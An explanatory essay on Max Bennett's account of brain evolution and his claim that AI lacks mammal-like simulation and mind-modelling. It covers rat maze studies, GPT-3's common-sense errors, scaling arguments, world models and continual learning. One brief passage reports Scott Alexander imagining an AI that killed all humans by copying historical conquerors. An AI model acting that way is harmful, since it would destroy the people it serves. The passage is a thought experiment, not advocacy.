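# Max Bennett on what current AI lacks compared with brains

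## Bennett's five steps of brain evolution and the two he says AI skipped

*A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), a book by the New York technology entrepreneur Max Bennett, describes how the human brain evolved and what that history can teach the builders of artificial intelligence (AI). Bennett divides some 600 million years of brain evolution into five steps, which he calls breakthroughs. He says AI has reproduced the first two and the fifth, language, but not the third, early mammals' ability to imagine a state of the world other than the present one, or the fourth, early primates' ability to model minds.

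Bennett came to brain evolution from business. He co-founded Bluecore, which sold machine-learning tools such as recommender systems to large online retailers, and then Alby, which helps companies put large language models (LLMs, neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text) on their shopping sites. He has little formal training in neuroscience. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett*, he described reading textbooks, emailing neuroscientists and taking a year off to write. Some of those neuroscientists became his mentors, including David Redish, whose laboratory supplied much of his best evidence. Before the book, he published its core ideas in two peer-reviewed papers in the summer of 2021, as sole author of both. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*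 (2021) offers thirteen hypotheses about when particular abilities arose. *Five Breakthroughs* (2021) groups such abilities into five steps and proposes brain circuits for each.

Bennett starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the 1980s, Moravec observed that computers easily do much that people find hard, such as playing checkers, but fail at what a one-year-old does without effort, such as seeing and moving about. His explanation was that perception and movement feel easy because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years evolving them. Bennett ran into the paradox at work, where his models had no common sense about which clothes make an outfit. William Bernstein, who reviewed the book for Advisor Perspectives in June 2024, recounts that Bennett grew up with reruns of *The Jetsons*, a 1960s cartoon about the future, and wondered why its smart watches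 and video calls had arrived but its robot housekeeper, Rosie, had not.

### The five steps

Bennett uses "breakthrough" to mean one new capability that explains many changes at once. He compares it to the arrival of electricity in nineteenth-century homes. Someone who studied the new cables, switches and circuit boards one at a time would struggle to say what each was for, and would find no single part responsible for reading at night. Electricity explains all of these changes, and also why television had to come later.

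The first breakthrough, steering, appeared around 600 million years ago in worm-like animals about the size of a grain of rice, which had the first brains. They sorted smells and other signals into good and bad, kept going while a food smell grew stronger and turned when it faded. For this they needed neurons and muscles, which earlier animals resembling sea anemones already had, and a place to weigh one signal against another. The modern nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, normally avoids copper but will cross a copper barrier if it is hungry enough or the food beyond smells strong enough.

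The second step, reinforcing, is learning by trial and error. Bennett places its origin in fish-like vertebrates about 500 million years ago. Reinforcing depends on steering because an animal cannot learn to predict reward unless its brain already marks certain things as good.

Simulating evolved in small mammals that hid from dinosaurs about 150 million years ago. Bennett credits it to the neocortex, the six-layered sheet of brain tissue found in mammals, which lets an animal imagine an action before taking it. He thinks simulating works by training the older reward system on imagined outcomes, so an animal without reinforcing could picture the future but gain nothing from it.

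Early primates then evolved new regions of neocortex that, according to Bennett, model the older neocortex. He calls the resulting ability mentalizing. It lets a primate represent its own intentions and knowledge and use that model to interpret others. Speaking, the step humans added, requires mentalizing because a speaker has to work out what the listener does not yet know.

### Learning with and without a model

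Bennett's argument about AI depends mostly on the difference between reinforcing and simulating, which he explains using a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how well each action tends to turn out in each situation and picks the best, without representing what the action will lead to.

Even this took decades to get right, because the move that wins a game of chess may come long before the end. Richard Sutton's solution, temporal-difference learning, lets the program learn from changes in its own expectations. After each step it computes an error:

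δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the program predicted in the situation it left, V(s′) is the future reward it predicts in the situation it has reached, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error strengthens the action that produced it. Dopamine neurons in monkeys and mice behave much like this error. They fire in a burst when a cue predicts a reward, but not when the expected reward arrives. Bennett extends the finding to fish, though he told The Cognitive Revolution that he knows of no direct recordings from their dopamine neurons.

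A model-based learner also has a set of probabilities for what will follow from each action in each situation. This model lets it simulate, which Bennett defines as running sequences of actions through the model and comparing the results before acting.

This strict definition makes the ability hard to detect from behaviour alone. A fish that has found food under one of many containers in a tank will swim back to the right one from any starting point, so it must have some map of the space. Bennett still classes it as model-free, because it only needs to have learned "from here, head there". He applies the same reasoning to a standard laboratory test in which mice learn that two levers give two different foods, eat their fill of one food, and then favour the lever for the other. Many researchers read this as a sign of planning, but Bennett argues that a model-free learner would do the same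 if hunger formed part of the situation it had learned about. Settling the question would require observing activity inside the brain at the moment of choice.

### Rats that look ahead and look back

Rats in a maze sometimes pause at a fork and turn their heads from one path to the other. Psychologists called this vicarious trial and error long before anyone could tell whether the rat was considering its options. Rats do it mostly when a choice is hard, and stop once they have a routine.

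Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota recorded place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in one particular spot. Redish's student Johnson gives the fullest account in *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008). In the Multiple-T maze, rats passed four forks, with food on only one side in any session. The Cued-choice maze had a single fork, and a tone signaled which arm had the reward. At the forks, firing shifted from cells for the rat's actual position to cells for places farther along the paths it might take. A summary on MindBlog, *Observing rat brains as they look to the future* (2007), puts one such episode at about half a second. These forward sweeps accompanied the rats' pauses and changed with the task and with experience, which suggests they were not just noise. The samples were small, with Johnson's learning curves covering six rats on the Multiple-T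 maze and two on the Cued-choice maze.

There is good evidence that rats represent possible futures, but weaker evidence that they use these sweeps to deliberate. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, damaged the hippocampus in rats and found that they chose less accurately in a task where the location of the reward kept changing. This shows that the hippocampus is necessary for such choices, but not that the sweeps are what it contributes. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found place cells alternating between two upcoming paths about eight times a second, far faster than a rat turns its head. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger near the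 decision point but did not appear to directly control which path the rat took.

A second experiment from Redish's laboratory, "Restaurant Row", concerned the past. In hour-long sessions, four rats ran around a ring about a metre across, with four spokes that each led to a feeder with a different flavour of food. At each spoke, a tone signalled how long the rat would have to wait for food, from 1 second up to 30 or 45, and the rat could wait or move on. Each rat had a stable limit on how long it would wait for each flavour, so the researchers could identify mistakes, in which a rat skipped a wait within its limit and then met one that was too long. They compared these moments with cases of bad luck, in which the rat met a wait that was too long after either accepting one within its limit or rightly skipping one above it.

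After a mistake, the rats paused and looked back towards the spoke they had skipped. They did this far less after bad luck. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the neocortex, and in the ventral striatum, an older structure, returned to the pattern they had shown when the rats entered that spoke. The rats were also more willing to accept the long wait, and when the food came they spent about 15 seconds on it instead of the usual 25. This is Bennett's best evidence that the rats simulated an alternative to what happened, because disappointment alone would not explain the difference between mistakes and bad luck. Bennett also writes that the more strongly the brain represented the lost option, the more likely the rat was to wait. The data trend that way, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests, since the p-values in the two regions, 0.051 and 0.057, are just above the usual 0.05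 threshold.

The evidence from these rats leaves two more gaps in the claim that simulating began with the mammalian neocortex. First, the place cells are in the hippocampus, which is older than the neocortex, so Bennett has to suppose that the neocortex starts the sweeps. He has some evidence for this. Rats with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the neocortex, can still find a hidden platform in a pool of water, but they falter when they have to start from a new place. Second, Bennett knew of no published attempt to look for vicarious trial and error, or for learning from alternatives, outside mammals, so he calls both hypotheses tentative. He adds that birds may plan their foraging, and that pigeons and cuttlefish-like animals pass tests of memory for past events, but he believes they evolved these abilities separately.

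### What AI has and what it skipped

Bennett drops most of his caution when he turns to machines. In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, an article for the Next Big Idea Club, he says that AI does not lack steering, reinforcement learning or language, but has "skipped the breakthroughs that evolved halfway through our brain's journey."

The three steps that Bennett thinks AI has taken each have a clear example. Early Roomba vacuum cleaners turned at random when they hit something, and later ones searched the surrounding area when they detected dirt, much as a nematode lingers where it has found food. Temporal-difference learning produced a strong backgammon program. LLMs handle language.

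The claim that AI skipped the mammalian step needs qualifying, because machines have planned since the 1950s. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess, plays out possible moves before choosing one. Bennett argues that a board game has fixed rules, full information and a limited list of moves, while a squirrel leaping between trees has noisy senses, changing needs and an unlimited choice of where to put each paw. He says the squirrel has a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that is accurate enough to predict the results of its actions. In the interview he split the problem into three parts: knowing when to stop and think, choosing which few of a vast number of futures to consider, and judging the outcomes. He could imagine a chain of LLMs doing all three but did not know how well it would work. He also said that neural networks cannot keep learning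 without losing what they knew, a gap that is not one of the five steps.

### From brains to machines

Bernstein admired the book but rejected this use of it. "Spoiler alert: Bennett fails," he wrote in Advisor Perspectives. Flying machines have little in common with birds, and he expects successful AI to have as little in common with brain tissue. One example in his review is how neurons adapt to light. Human eyes cope with light levels that vary over eleven orders of magnitude, but a neuron's firing rate varies over only two or three, so neurons reset their rate to suit the surroundings. Adaptation works around a limit that an engineer working in silicon need not accept.

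Bennett concedes much of this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that brains must save energy, and that evolution can only make small changes to what is already there, which each generation has to survive. Engineers can use more power and throw a bad design away. He therefore expects AI to work quite differently from brains, at least in the near term, and says the hard part is judging which features of the brain are worth borrowing.

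The objection weakens some of his claims more than others. An aeroplane needs lift even though it does not flap its wings. If a world model is like lift, something any agent needs to act well in the physical world, then Bennett can be right that AI lacks one even if engineers end up building one that works differently from a mammal's. His own evidence favours this reading, since octopuses and their relatives have no neocortex but still pass a test of a kind of memory that he traces to the neocortex in mammals. His bolder claims in the Next Big Idea Club article are harder to defend. He writes that the secret of household robots lies in the brains of squirrels and rats, and that primate neocortex holds the "algorithmic blueprint" for machines that understand minds. In the interview he was more modest, and said the book was not necessarily a roadmap for building AI.

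His thesis is also hard to reconcile with his account of how the steps depend on each other. Bennett holds that in animals, language was possible only after mentalizing, and mentalizing only after simulating. Yet by his own account, AI reached language without either. He could reply that LLMs' language is more limited than human speech. Otherwise, the order of the steps does not apply to machines, which can learn from an enormous written record that no early human had. In that case, the fact that AI skipped a step does not prove that it must go back and acquire it.

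Bennett calls the five steps a model rather than a theory, a "first approximation" of a process that involved far more than five changes, and he has said that someone else could fairly count three steps or seven. He also doesn't think the steps add up to intelligence in general. His book doesn't define intelligence, and he doubts that there will be a single artificial general intelligence. Like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, he expects systems specialised for different kinds of task. He thinks people who talk about intelligence usually mean a collection of human-like abilities. On that view, the two missing steps show how far AI is from working like a person, but they don't limit what it can do in a domain that suits it better.

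## World models and physical common sense

Bennett's main evidence that LLMs skipped simulating comes from questions he put to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *What the evolution of our own brains can tell us*, an extract from his book that Engadget published, he argues that people answer questions in two ways. When someone begins "Roses are red, violets are", the next word comes automatically, and Bennett thinks the brain's language areas produce it much as GPT-3 would. He acknowledges that GPT-3 did more than memorize, because it could continue sentences it had never seen. Other questions make people stop and picture a scene or work through a sum. He calls this running an inner simulation, the same ability he sees in rats that look ahead at a fork in a maze.

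In June 2022, he gave GPT-3 four unfinished sentences of the second kind. It got all four wrong.

| Question | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| If 3x + 1 = 3, what is x? | 1 | 2/3 |
| What do you see if you look toward the sky from a windowless basement? | A star | The ceiling |
| You jump for a baseball 100 feet above your head. What happens? | You catch it | You miss |
| You are driving from New York to Los Angeles. Where are you an hour after Chicago? | At the Pacific Ocean | In the Midwest, about 2,000 miles from the coast |

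Bennett says people get these right because their imagined world follows the rules of the real one. If you imagine adding one finger to three and then count, you reach four, although imagination doesn't have to work that way. Children learn words by attaching them to a simulation they already have, as when a parent and child look at the same cup and the parent names it. GPT-3 learned only from sequences of words. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly contrasts people, who actively seek information, with LLMs, which passively predict text.

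Simulating can also mislead. Bennett's example is Tom, who is meek, wears glasses and likes soft music. Most people guess that Tom is a librarian rather than a construction worker, because he resembles the librarian they imagine. Bennett supposes that there are 100 construction workers for every librarian, and that 95% of librarians are meek but only 5% of construction workers are. Meek construction workers would then outnumber meek librarians by about five to one, so Tom is about five times as likely to work in construction.

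Bennett cites the cognitive reflection test as evidence that people have both systems. Its questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes longer to reach. One question asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Another asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In December 2022, GPT-3 answered ten cents and 100 minutes, as people do when they don't stop to think.

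These results fit Bennett's view that GPT-3 had the automatic system but not the other. They are thin evidence, though, because he reports only one answer to each question, and because GPT-3 had learned to continue all kinds of text, including fiction, where a fielder can make a physically impossible catch. Bennett also defines simulating broadly enough to include both picturing a basement and moving values around in an equation. By that standard, a model that writes out the steps of an equation might be simulating.

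### What changed with GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, tested an early version. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe asking it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. They gave the same puzzle to ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model. ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on the nail and putting the laptop and book on top. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, and then adding the closed laptop, the bottle and finally the nail. GPT-4's answer took account of shape, weight and strength, which GPT-3's answers to Bennett did not. However, this is only one puzzle, and the researchers picked it to illustrate the improvement.

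The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault ran a larger test the same month, with less favorable results. In *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, on his blog xcorr, he asked GPT-4 to pick the odd one out in 1,000 sets of three objects, taken from a study in which many people had done the same. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 63% of the time. The previous model, GPT-3.5, reached 55%, and only when Mineault took the majority vote of its answers to three orderings of each set. Guessing would score 33%, and he estimated the highest achievable score at about 92%. From an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, GPT-4 picked the anchor because it was heavy. People picked the banana peel, the only one that isn't manufactured. When Mineault said he had soup and a fork but no spoon, GPT-4 suggested scooping the soup up with the fork.

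Mineault's explanation, which is close to Bennett's, is that people rarely write down the most basic facts about objects, so a model trained on text can miss them. But his main test doesn't measure physical understanding directly, because the sets have no correct answers, and a model could predict exactly how an anchor falls and still group it differently from most people.

### The argument from scaling

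Believers in scaling had expected GPT-4's progress. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out their argument in 2022. He was replying to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, not to Bennett, whose book had not come out yet. Marcus had collected mistakes by GPT-2 and GPT-3 and concluded that the systems had no models of the world and that more text would not give them any. He offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4 he would find many failures in its physical and causal reasoning. Alexander turned down the bet because he also expected Marcus to find them, but he disputed that such failures prove a faculty is missing.

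GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had more than 100 billion. Alexander put the human brain's count at 100 trillion, though he called the comparison irresponsible. Each model had fixed many of its predecessor's errors. For illustration, he supposed that GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might put to a person, and GPT-3 40%. Marcus could not name a kind of problem that would defeat every later model, so Alexander saw no reason to assume that progress would stop short of 100%.

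He also doubted that modelling the world is a separate faculty. When he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would say she lacked a part of the brain that adults have. He suggested that brains start by predicting simple patterns and build up to deeper ones, and that a world model is among the deepest. In support, he noted that humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, which left time to enlarge the brain but not to redesign it. He was about 50% confident in this account.

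That last point does little to weaken Bennett's argument, because he places the origin of simulating 150 million years ago, when mammals did evolve a new brain structure. He also thinks scale explains much of what came later. In a 2024 episode of *The Orthogonal Bet*, a podcast from the investment firm Lux Capital, he speculated that the neocortex could grow quickly because it is a layered sheet that works in parallel. Birds simulate with a structure made of clusters, which may be harder to enlarge. So Bennett and Alexander agree that scale can achieve a great deal with the right kind of network. It is still an open question whether the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, is the right kind.

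On the podcast, Bennett said that those who think scale is enough might be right, but it was not "a foregone conclusion". He wanted some researchers to keep borrowing ideas from mammal brains in case scaling stopped producing gains. In his book, he wrote that the answers to his four questions can come only from an inner simulated world, but by 2024 he accepted that bigger LLMs might "circumvent the need" for a world model in many practical uses.

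Marcus has since argued that scaling alone did not produce most of the recent progress. In a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, he credited the software that developers wrap around LLMs, such as loops and tools for running Python code, which he regards as classical, rule-based AI. This complicates Alexander's argument, because later models may have fixed earlier errors with the help of such software. For example, an LLM that writes a program to work out where a ball will land is using a simulator outside its neural network.

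### Learning to simulate, or doing without

Newer models answer everyday physical questions far better than GPT-3 did. Bennett's questions are no longer a useful test, because they were published in 2023 and recent models were probably trained on them and their answers.

An LLM may succeed here because it has learned an inner simulation, since simulating the world is a good way to predict what people write about it, or because it has seen so many examples that it can do without one. Bennett told Lux Capital that he would worry about putting the second kind of LLM in a robot that helps old people at home, because it might make serious mistakes in situations its training did not cover. Alexander cares less about the difference, because an AI that only copies patterns could be just as deadly. He imagines alien archaeologists who find that an AI killed all humans by copying the patterns of Caesar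 and Alexander the Great, and who conclude that it was never truly intelligent.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how LLMs internally represent commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. They found directions in a model's internal activity along which a sentence's position indicates which kind of event it describes. In the paper's 2025 version, they reported that these directions emerge in a consistent order as models become more competent through more training or greater size. The directions also helped to predict fine differences in how people classify such sentences. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes the result as "something like an understanding". The gradual emergence fits Alexander's view that a network acquires deeper patterns as it grows.

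*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that LLMs assign to sentences describing improbable and impossible events. Under some conditions, every model tested did worse than chance, assigning higher probabilities to the impossible events than to the merely improbable ones. In one of the impossible sentences, a car gets a parking ticket from the brake. The word "brake" often appears near "car", which probably raised the sentence's probability.

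Both results can be true, because a model may represent the difference between impossible and improbable events while word associations still outweigh it when the model predicts the next word. The models that Michaelov and colleagues name, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, all date from 2024, so the leading models of 2026 may do better. Neither experiment tests for simulation in Bennett's sense, since a model can recognise that brakes don't write parking tickets without working out what would happen next in any scene.

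Yann LeCun, whose doubts about a single general intelligence Bennett shares, thinks predicting what happens next is the ability that matters. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that LLMs are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." He wants to train systems on video, audio and other noisy data instead of large amounts of text. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to do this, so he has a financial stake in the argument. Even he expects that in five years researchers will, at best, be confident they are on a good path to human-like intelligence.

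GPT-4 could work out how to stack eggs under a laptop in 2023, so "completely helpless" is too strong. LeCun's point about actions is better. An agent that writes software can often manage without predicting much, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again, but a robot holding a wine glass would break it by letting go to see what happens.

Some models trained on video come closer to his definition. San Diego State University's *A talk on world models* describes Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates a scene from a written prompt and keeps it consistent as the user moves around, including the parts that are out of view. It also describes V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on at Meta. This model learns from raw video and then controls a robot arm that picks up objects it has not seen before. Both systems deal with the effects of actions, which Bennett's questions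 to GPT-3 could test only through words. But a convincing scene may not be accurate enough for a robot, which also needs information that a camera can't show directly, such as a pan's weight.

Bennett expected a similar division of labour. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a household robot would probably combine subsystems rather than run on a single scaled-up model, perhaps with one for recognising objects, one for language, one for memory and a separate world model.

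### Three problems of planning

Even with an accurate world model, a robot would face Bennett's three planning problems: when to stop and think, which futures to consider and how to judge them. He thinks each may need its own technical advance.

Mammals act mostly on habit, and Bennett suspects that uncertainty makes them pause. The uncertainty might arise in the basal ganglia, an older part of the brain that learns which actions lead to reward, when they favour several actions at once. Or it might arise in the neocortex, when it cannot predict what will happen next. This would explain why rats look back and forth mainly at difficult forks.

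Choosing which futures to consider is hard because there are so many. Even a simple robot arm can move in far more ways than a computer could check. AlphaZero started with a model-free learner's estimates and played out only the promising moves. Bennett thinks mammals may do something similar. He adds that AlphaZero used the same search strategy for every move, while mammals have several and can recognise when to use each (a passage discussed by the blogger cm, 2025, in *Robots Doing Dishes*). He suggests that the front of the neocortex helps by modelling the animal's own behaviour, which may narrow what is worth simulating.

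In early 2024, Bennett imagined a chain of LLMs in which one small model would keep deciding whether to stop and think, a second would generate possible futures, and a third would evaluate them. LLMs planned poorly at the time. The computer scientist Cal Newport criticized GPT-4 for this in *ChatGPT Can’t Plan. This Matters* (2024), drawing on a talk by Bubeck.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced later that year, put much of Bennett's chain into a single LLM. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and can try one approach, detect a mistake and go back. Many spend longer on harder questions, which partly solves the problem of when to think. Their training makes some next steps far more likely than others, which narrows the search much as in AlphaZero.

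Outcomes are easier to judge in some subjects than in others. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can reward a model for reasoning that leads to a correct result. Someone checking a plan for carrying a stack of wet plates has to let a robot try it or simulate the attempt accurately. Reasoning models can therefore become very good at mathematics and programming without the kind of world model that Bennett attributes to squirrels.

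### Robots that do the dishes

Bennett's favourite test of a world model is washing the dishes. In May 2025, cm wrote that there were robots that did backflips and AI that passed professional exams, but still no household robot that did the dishes. V-JEPA 2's robot arm can pick up unfamiliar objects, which is one of the necessary skills, but dishwashing also involves slippery plates, fragile glasses and cutlery hidden under the suds. In 2024, Bennett said there was a chance that people would look back in five years on a "hype cycle" that had still not produced such a robot, though he added that he might be wrong. That period runs until 2029, so events in 2026 cannot settle the question.

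The continued absence of such robots would not prove much about world models, because clumsy hands or high prices could also keep robots out of kitchens. A successful robot would be more informative. If it used a separate world model to try out movements before making them, Bennett would have been right that simulation is needed, even if nothing in the machine resembled a neocortex. If it ran on one large transformer, engineers would not have needed to add simulation themselves, but researchers would still have to examine the network to find out whether it had learned to simulate.

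## Learning continually without forgetting

A robot in a real kitchen would have to learn where its owner keeps the bowls without getting worse at anything it could already do. Researchers call this continual learning. In early 2024, Bennett told The Cognitive Revolution that if he did more neuroscience research, he would spend his time on this.

Bennett compared an LLM with a person who hears a new concept explained and remembers it without forgetting anything else. An LLM doesn't keep what a user tells it, because developers freeze its weights, the parameters that store what it has learned, before release. One reason they do this is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a neural network trains on new data. Bennett called this "a foundational problem with the way these models work." He had seen it in his own fine-tuning experiments, which trained finished models further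 on small, specialised datasets. The models soon fitted the new examples too closely and got worse at tasks they used to manage.

### How new training damages old knowledge

A network's loss on a task is a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If the network is training on task B with steps of size η, each step changes the weights by −η∇L_B. To a first approximation, the loss on an older task A then changes by

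ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on B also lowers the loss on A. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and the loss on A stays the same. If they conflict, the product is negative and the loss on A rises. Nothing in the training step prevents this, because the step depends only on the loss on B.

A single unit with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (0.5, 0.5). For task A, the input (1, 1) should give 1, and it does. For task B, the input (1, 0) should give 0, but the unit gives 0.5. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the error when the second input is 0. The weights end at (0, 0.5), which gives the right answer for B but lowers the answer for A from 1 to 0.5.

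The formula predicts no damage on the first step, because A starts with no error and so its gradient is zero. Once w₁ has dropped a little, the gradients conflict, because reducing A's error now requires higher weights while training on B keeps lowering w₁.

The unit can solve both tasks with the weights (0, 1), and it reaches them when trained on both together. It forgot A because no example of A was present to push w₂ up while B pushed w₁ down.

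### Surprise, replay and backpropagation

Bennett offered two ideas about how brains avoid forgetting old knowledge as they learn. One is that connections between neurons change only at moments of surprise. When a prediction fails, the brain may release chemicals called neuromodulators that allow the connections they reach to change. On an ordinary day, when most things go as expected, little of what the brain already knows would be at risk.

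This would make damaging changes rarer without making any single change safer. In the example, the unit outputs 0.5 when the target is 0. That error counts as a surprise, so the unit would learn B and lose A as before.

His other idea is to repair the damage through replay. Suppose that after learning B, the unit practises a remembered example of A until it gets it right, then B again, and so on. The weights go from (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), back to (0, 0.75), then to (0.125, 0.875) and (0, 0.875). Each round of practice halves the remaining error on A, and the weights approach (0, 1).

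A long-standing theory holds that the hippocampus makes something like this possible in the brain. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually. This lets the neocortex learn each new memory slowly, mixed in with other experiences. Bennett speculated that AI agents might also need periods of sleep in which they replay what they know through "generative replay", where the network produces its own practice material. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that machine-learning researchers have generally stored exact copies of past experiences instead, which seemed impractical as tasks grew more numerous and complex.

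Bennett told Lux Capital that people rebuild a memory from a compressed trace each time they recall it, and that the rebuilding can alter it. He gave the example of eyewitnesses whose confident but false memories helped convict people whom DNA evidence later cleared. He admires the brain's ability to learn one thing without forgetting another, even though the details of a memory may change.

Bennett doesn't expect any of this to replace backpropagation, the method that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. He called it "almost too perfect", because it adjusts every weight precisely to suit the current data. Brains may use a less exact rule together with some trick that protects older knowledge. If researchers find the trick, he thinks they can add it to backpropagation, and he would be surprised if the field abandoned the method within ten years. As an illustration, which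 he said was "definitely not the answer", he imagined an agent that notices it is uncertain about a new object, handles the object until it has gathered enough data, and only then updates its weights.

### Rejecting what is false

Bennett also wants AI to check new information against what it already knows, and preventing forgetting would not be enough to achieve this. If someone tells you that one plus one equals four, you try to work out how it could fit with what you know, and you reject it until it makes sense. A network fine-tuned on the same statement starts learning it at once, however badly it fits with everything else the network has learned.

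Bennett developed the point with Lux Capital later in 2024. He argued that ChatGPT would believe the world was flat if that were the claim in its training data, so people have to do an enormous amount of work to keep falsehoods out. A good scientist given the same claim would run experiments and reject it. Bennett thought an AI that could test hypotheses this way "could be the final breakthrough", and that without it, misinformation might become a catastrophic problem as AI spreads.

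He distinguished this ability from the curiosity that AI researchers already know how to build. DeepMind's programs struggled with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* because its rewards are rare. Researchers made progress by training a second system to predict the next frame and rewarding the game-playing program whenever the prediction was poor. The program then sought out new rooms, and moved on once the second system could predict what would happen there. This teaches a program to explore, but Bennett also wants one that detects when a new fact contradicts its model of the world, and then tests the fact, revises the model or rejects the fact.

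He returned to the subject on 30 December 2025, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Your Brain is Running a Simulation Right Now [Max Bennett]* (2025). According to the show's description, he holds that ChatGPT has a model of some kind, but not a world model that would let it form a hypothesis, test it and update its beliefs, and that GPT "can't run experiments or reject information it knows to be false."

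This is too sweeping a description of a model in use. If you tell a current LLM in conversation that one plus one is four, it will usually disagree. The weakness is in training, where the loss measures only how well the network predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

Surprise won't solve this problem. "One plus one equals four" is very surprising to anyone who can add, so a learner that changed its weights whenever a prediction failed would readily accept it. But a learner that rejected everything inconsistent with its model could never correct the model's mistakes. Bennett's solution is to test claims, which works well for sums or the shape of the Earth. It works less well for the many things people believe because someone told them, such as the date of a battle. For those, an AI would also need to judge which sources to trust, and Bennett says little about how it would.

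Until someone solves this, freezing the weights also protects the model. Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Fixing only the forgetting would make this worse, because the model would also retain the falsehoods people fed it.

### Does forgetting need a new method?

Some people at the leading laboratories think continual learning is less difficult than Bennett suggests. In August 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems." His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others side with Bennett. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

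The optimists' best technical argument is that large networks forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that older research mostly used small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks tend to be sparser and closer to perpendicular, so the dot product in the formula is closer to zero. Pretraining, initial training on a huge body of data, also reduces forgetting, and its benefit grows with scale. Developers already train LLMs in several stages on very different data, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Even when a network performs worse on an old task, its inner layers often still hold the relevant information, and retraining the output layers can recover much of the ability.

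This weakens Bennett's claim that forgetting is fundamental, but it doesn't remove the problem. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger LLMs may forget more, and developers still mix old data with new to limit forgetting. They also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This works better for small adjustments than for large new skills.

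Google has tried changing the network's design with Titans, an architecture first published in December 2024. Its core model stays frozen while a small memory module beside it updates its weights whenever something surprising happens. Bennett suggested that brains do something close to this, but Titans confines the changes to the memory module. In November 2025, Google researchers followed it with Nested Learning, which combines fast layers that change immediately with slow layers that hold steady. HOPE, a model they built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks.

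HOPE is small, however. Its versions have between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion. HOPE did better at keeping memories on the benchmarks, but they did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models probably just "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, also doubted that his method was enough.

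Richard Sutton, whose temporal-difference learning underlies Bennett's account of the second breakthrough, agrees with Bennett about today's models but not about how hard the problem is. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. They had reason to sound confident, because they had discussed investment with their hosts that day.

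The first part of their solution gives each weight its own step size and trains the network to set those sizes. Most weights would barely move in response to a new example, so most old knowledge would survive. This couldn't work by itself in the two-weight example, because task B depends only on w₁. A tiny step size for w₁ would protect task A but prevent the unit from learning B. A large network has more weights that an old task hardly uses, and the method would have to find them.

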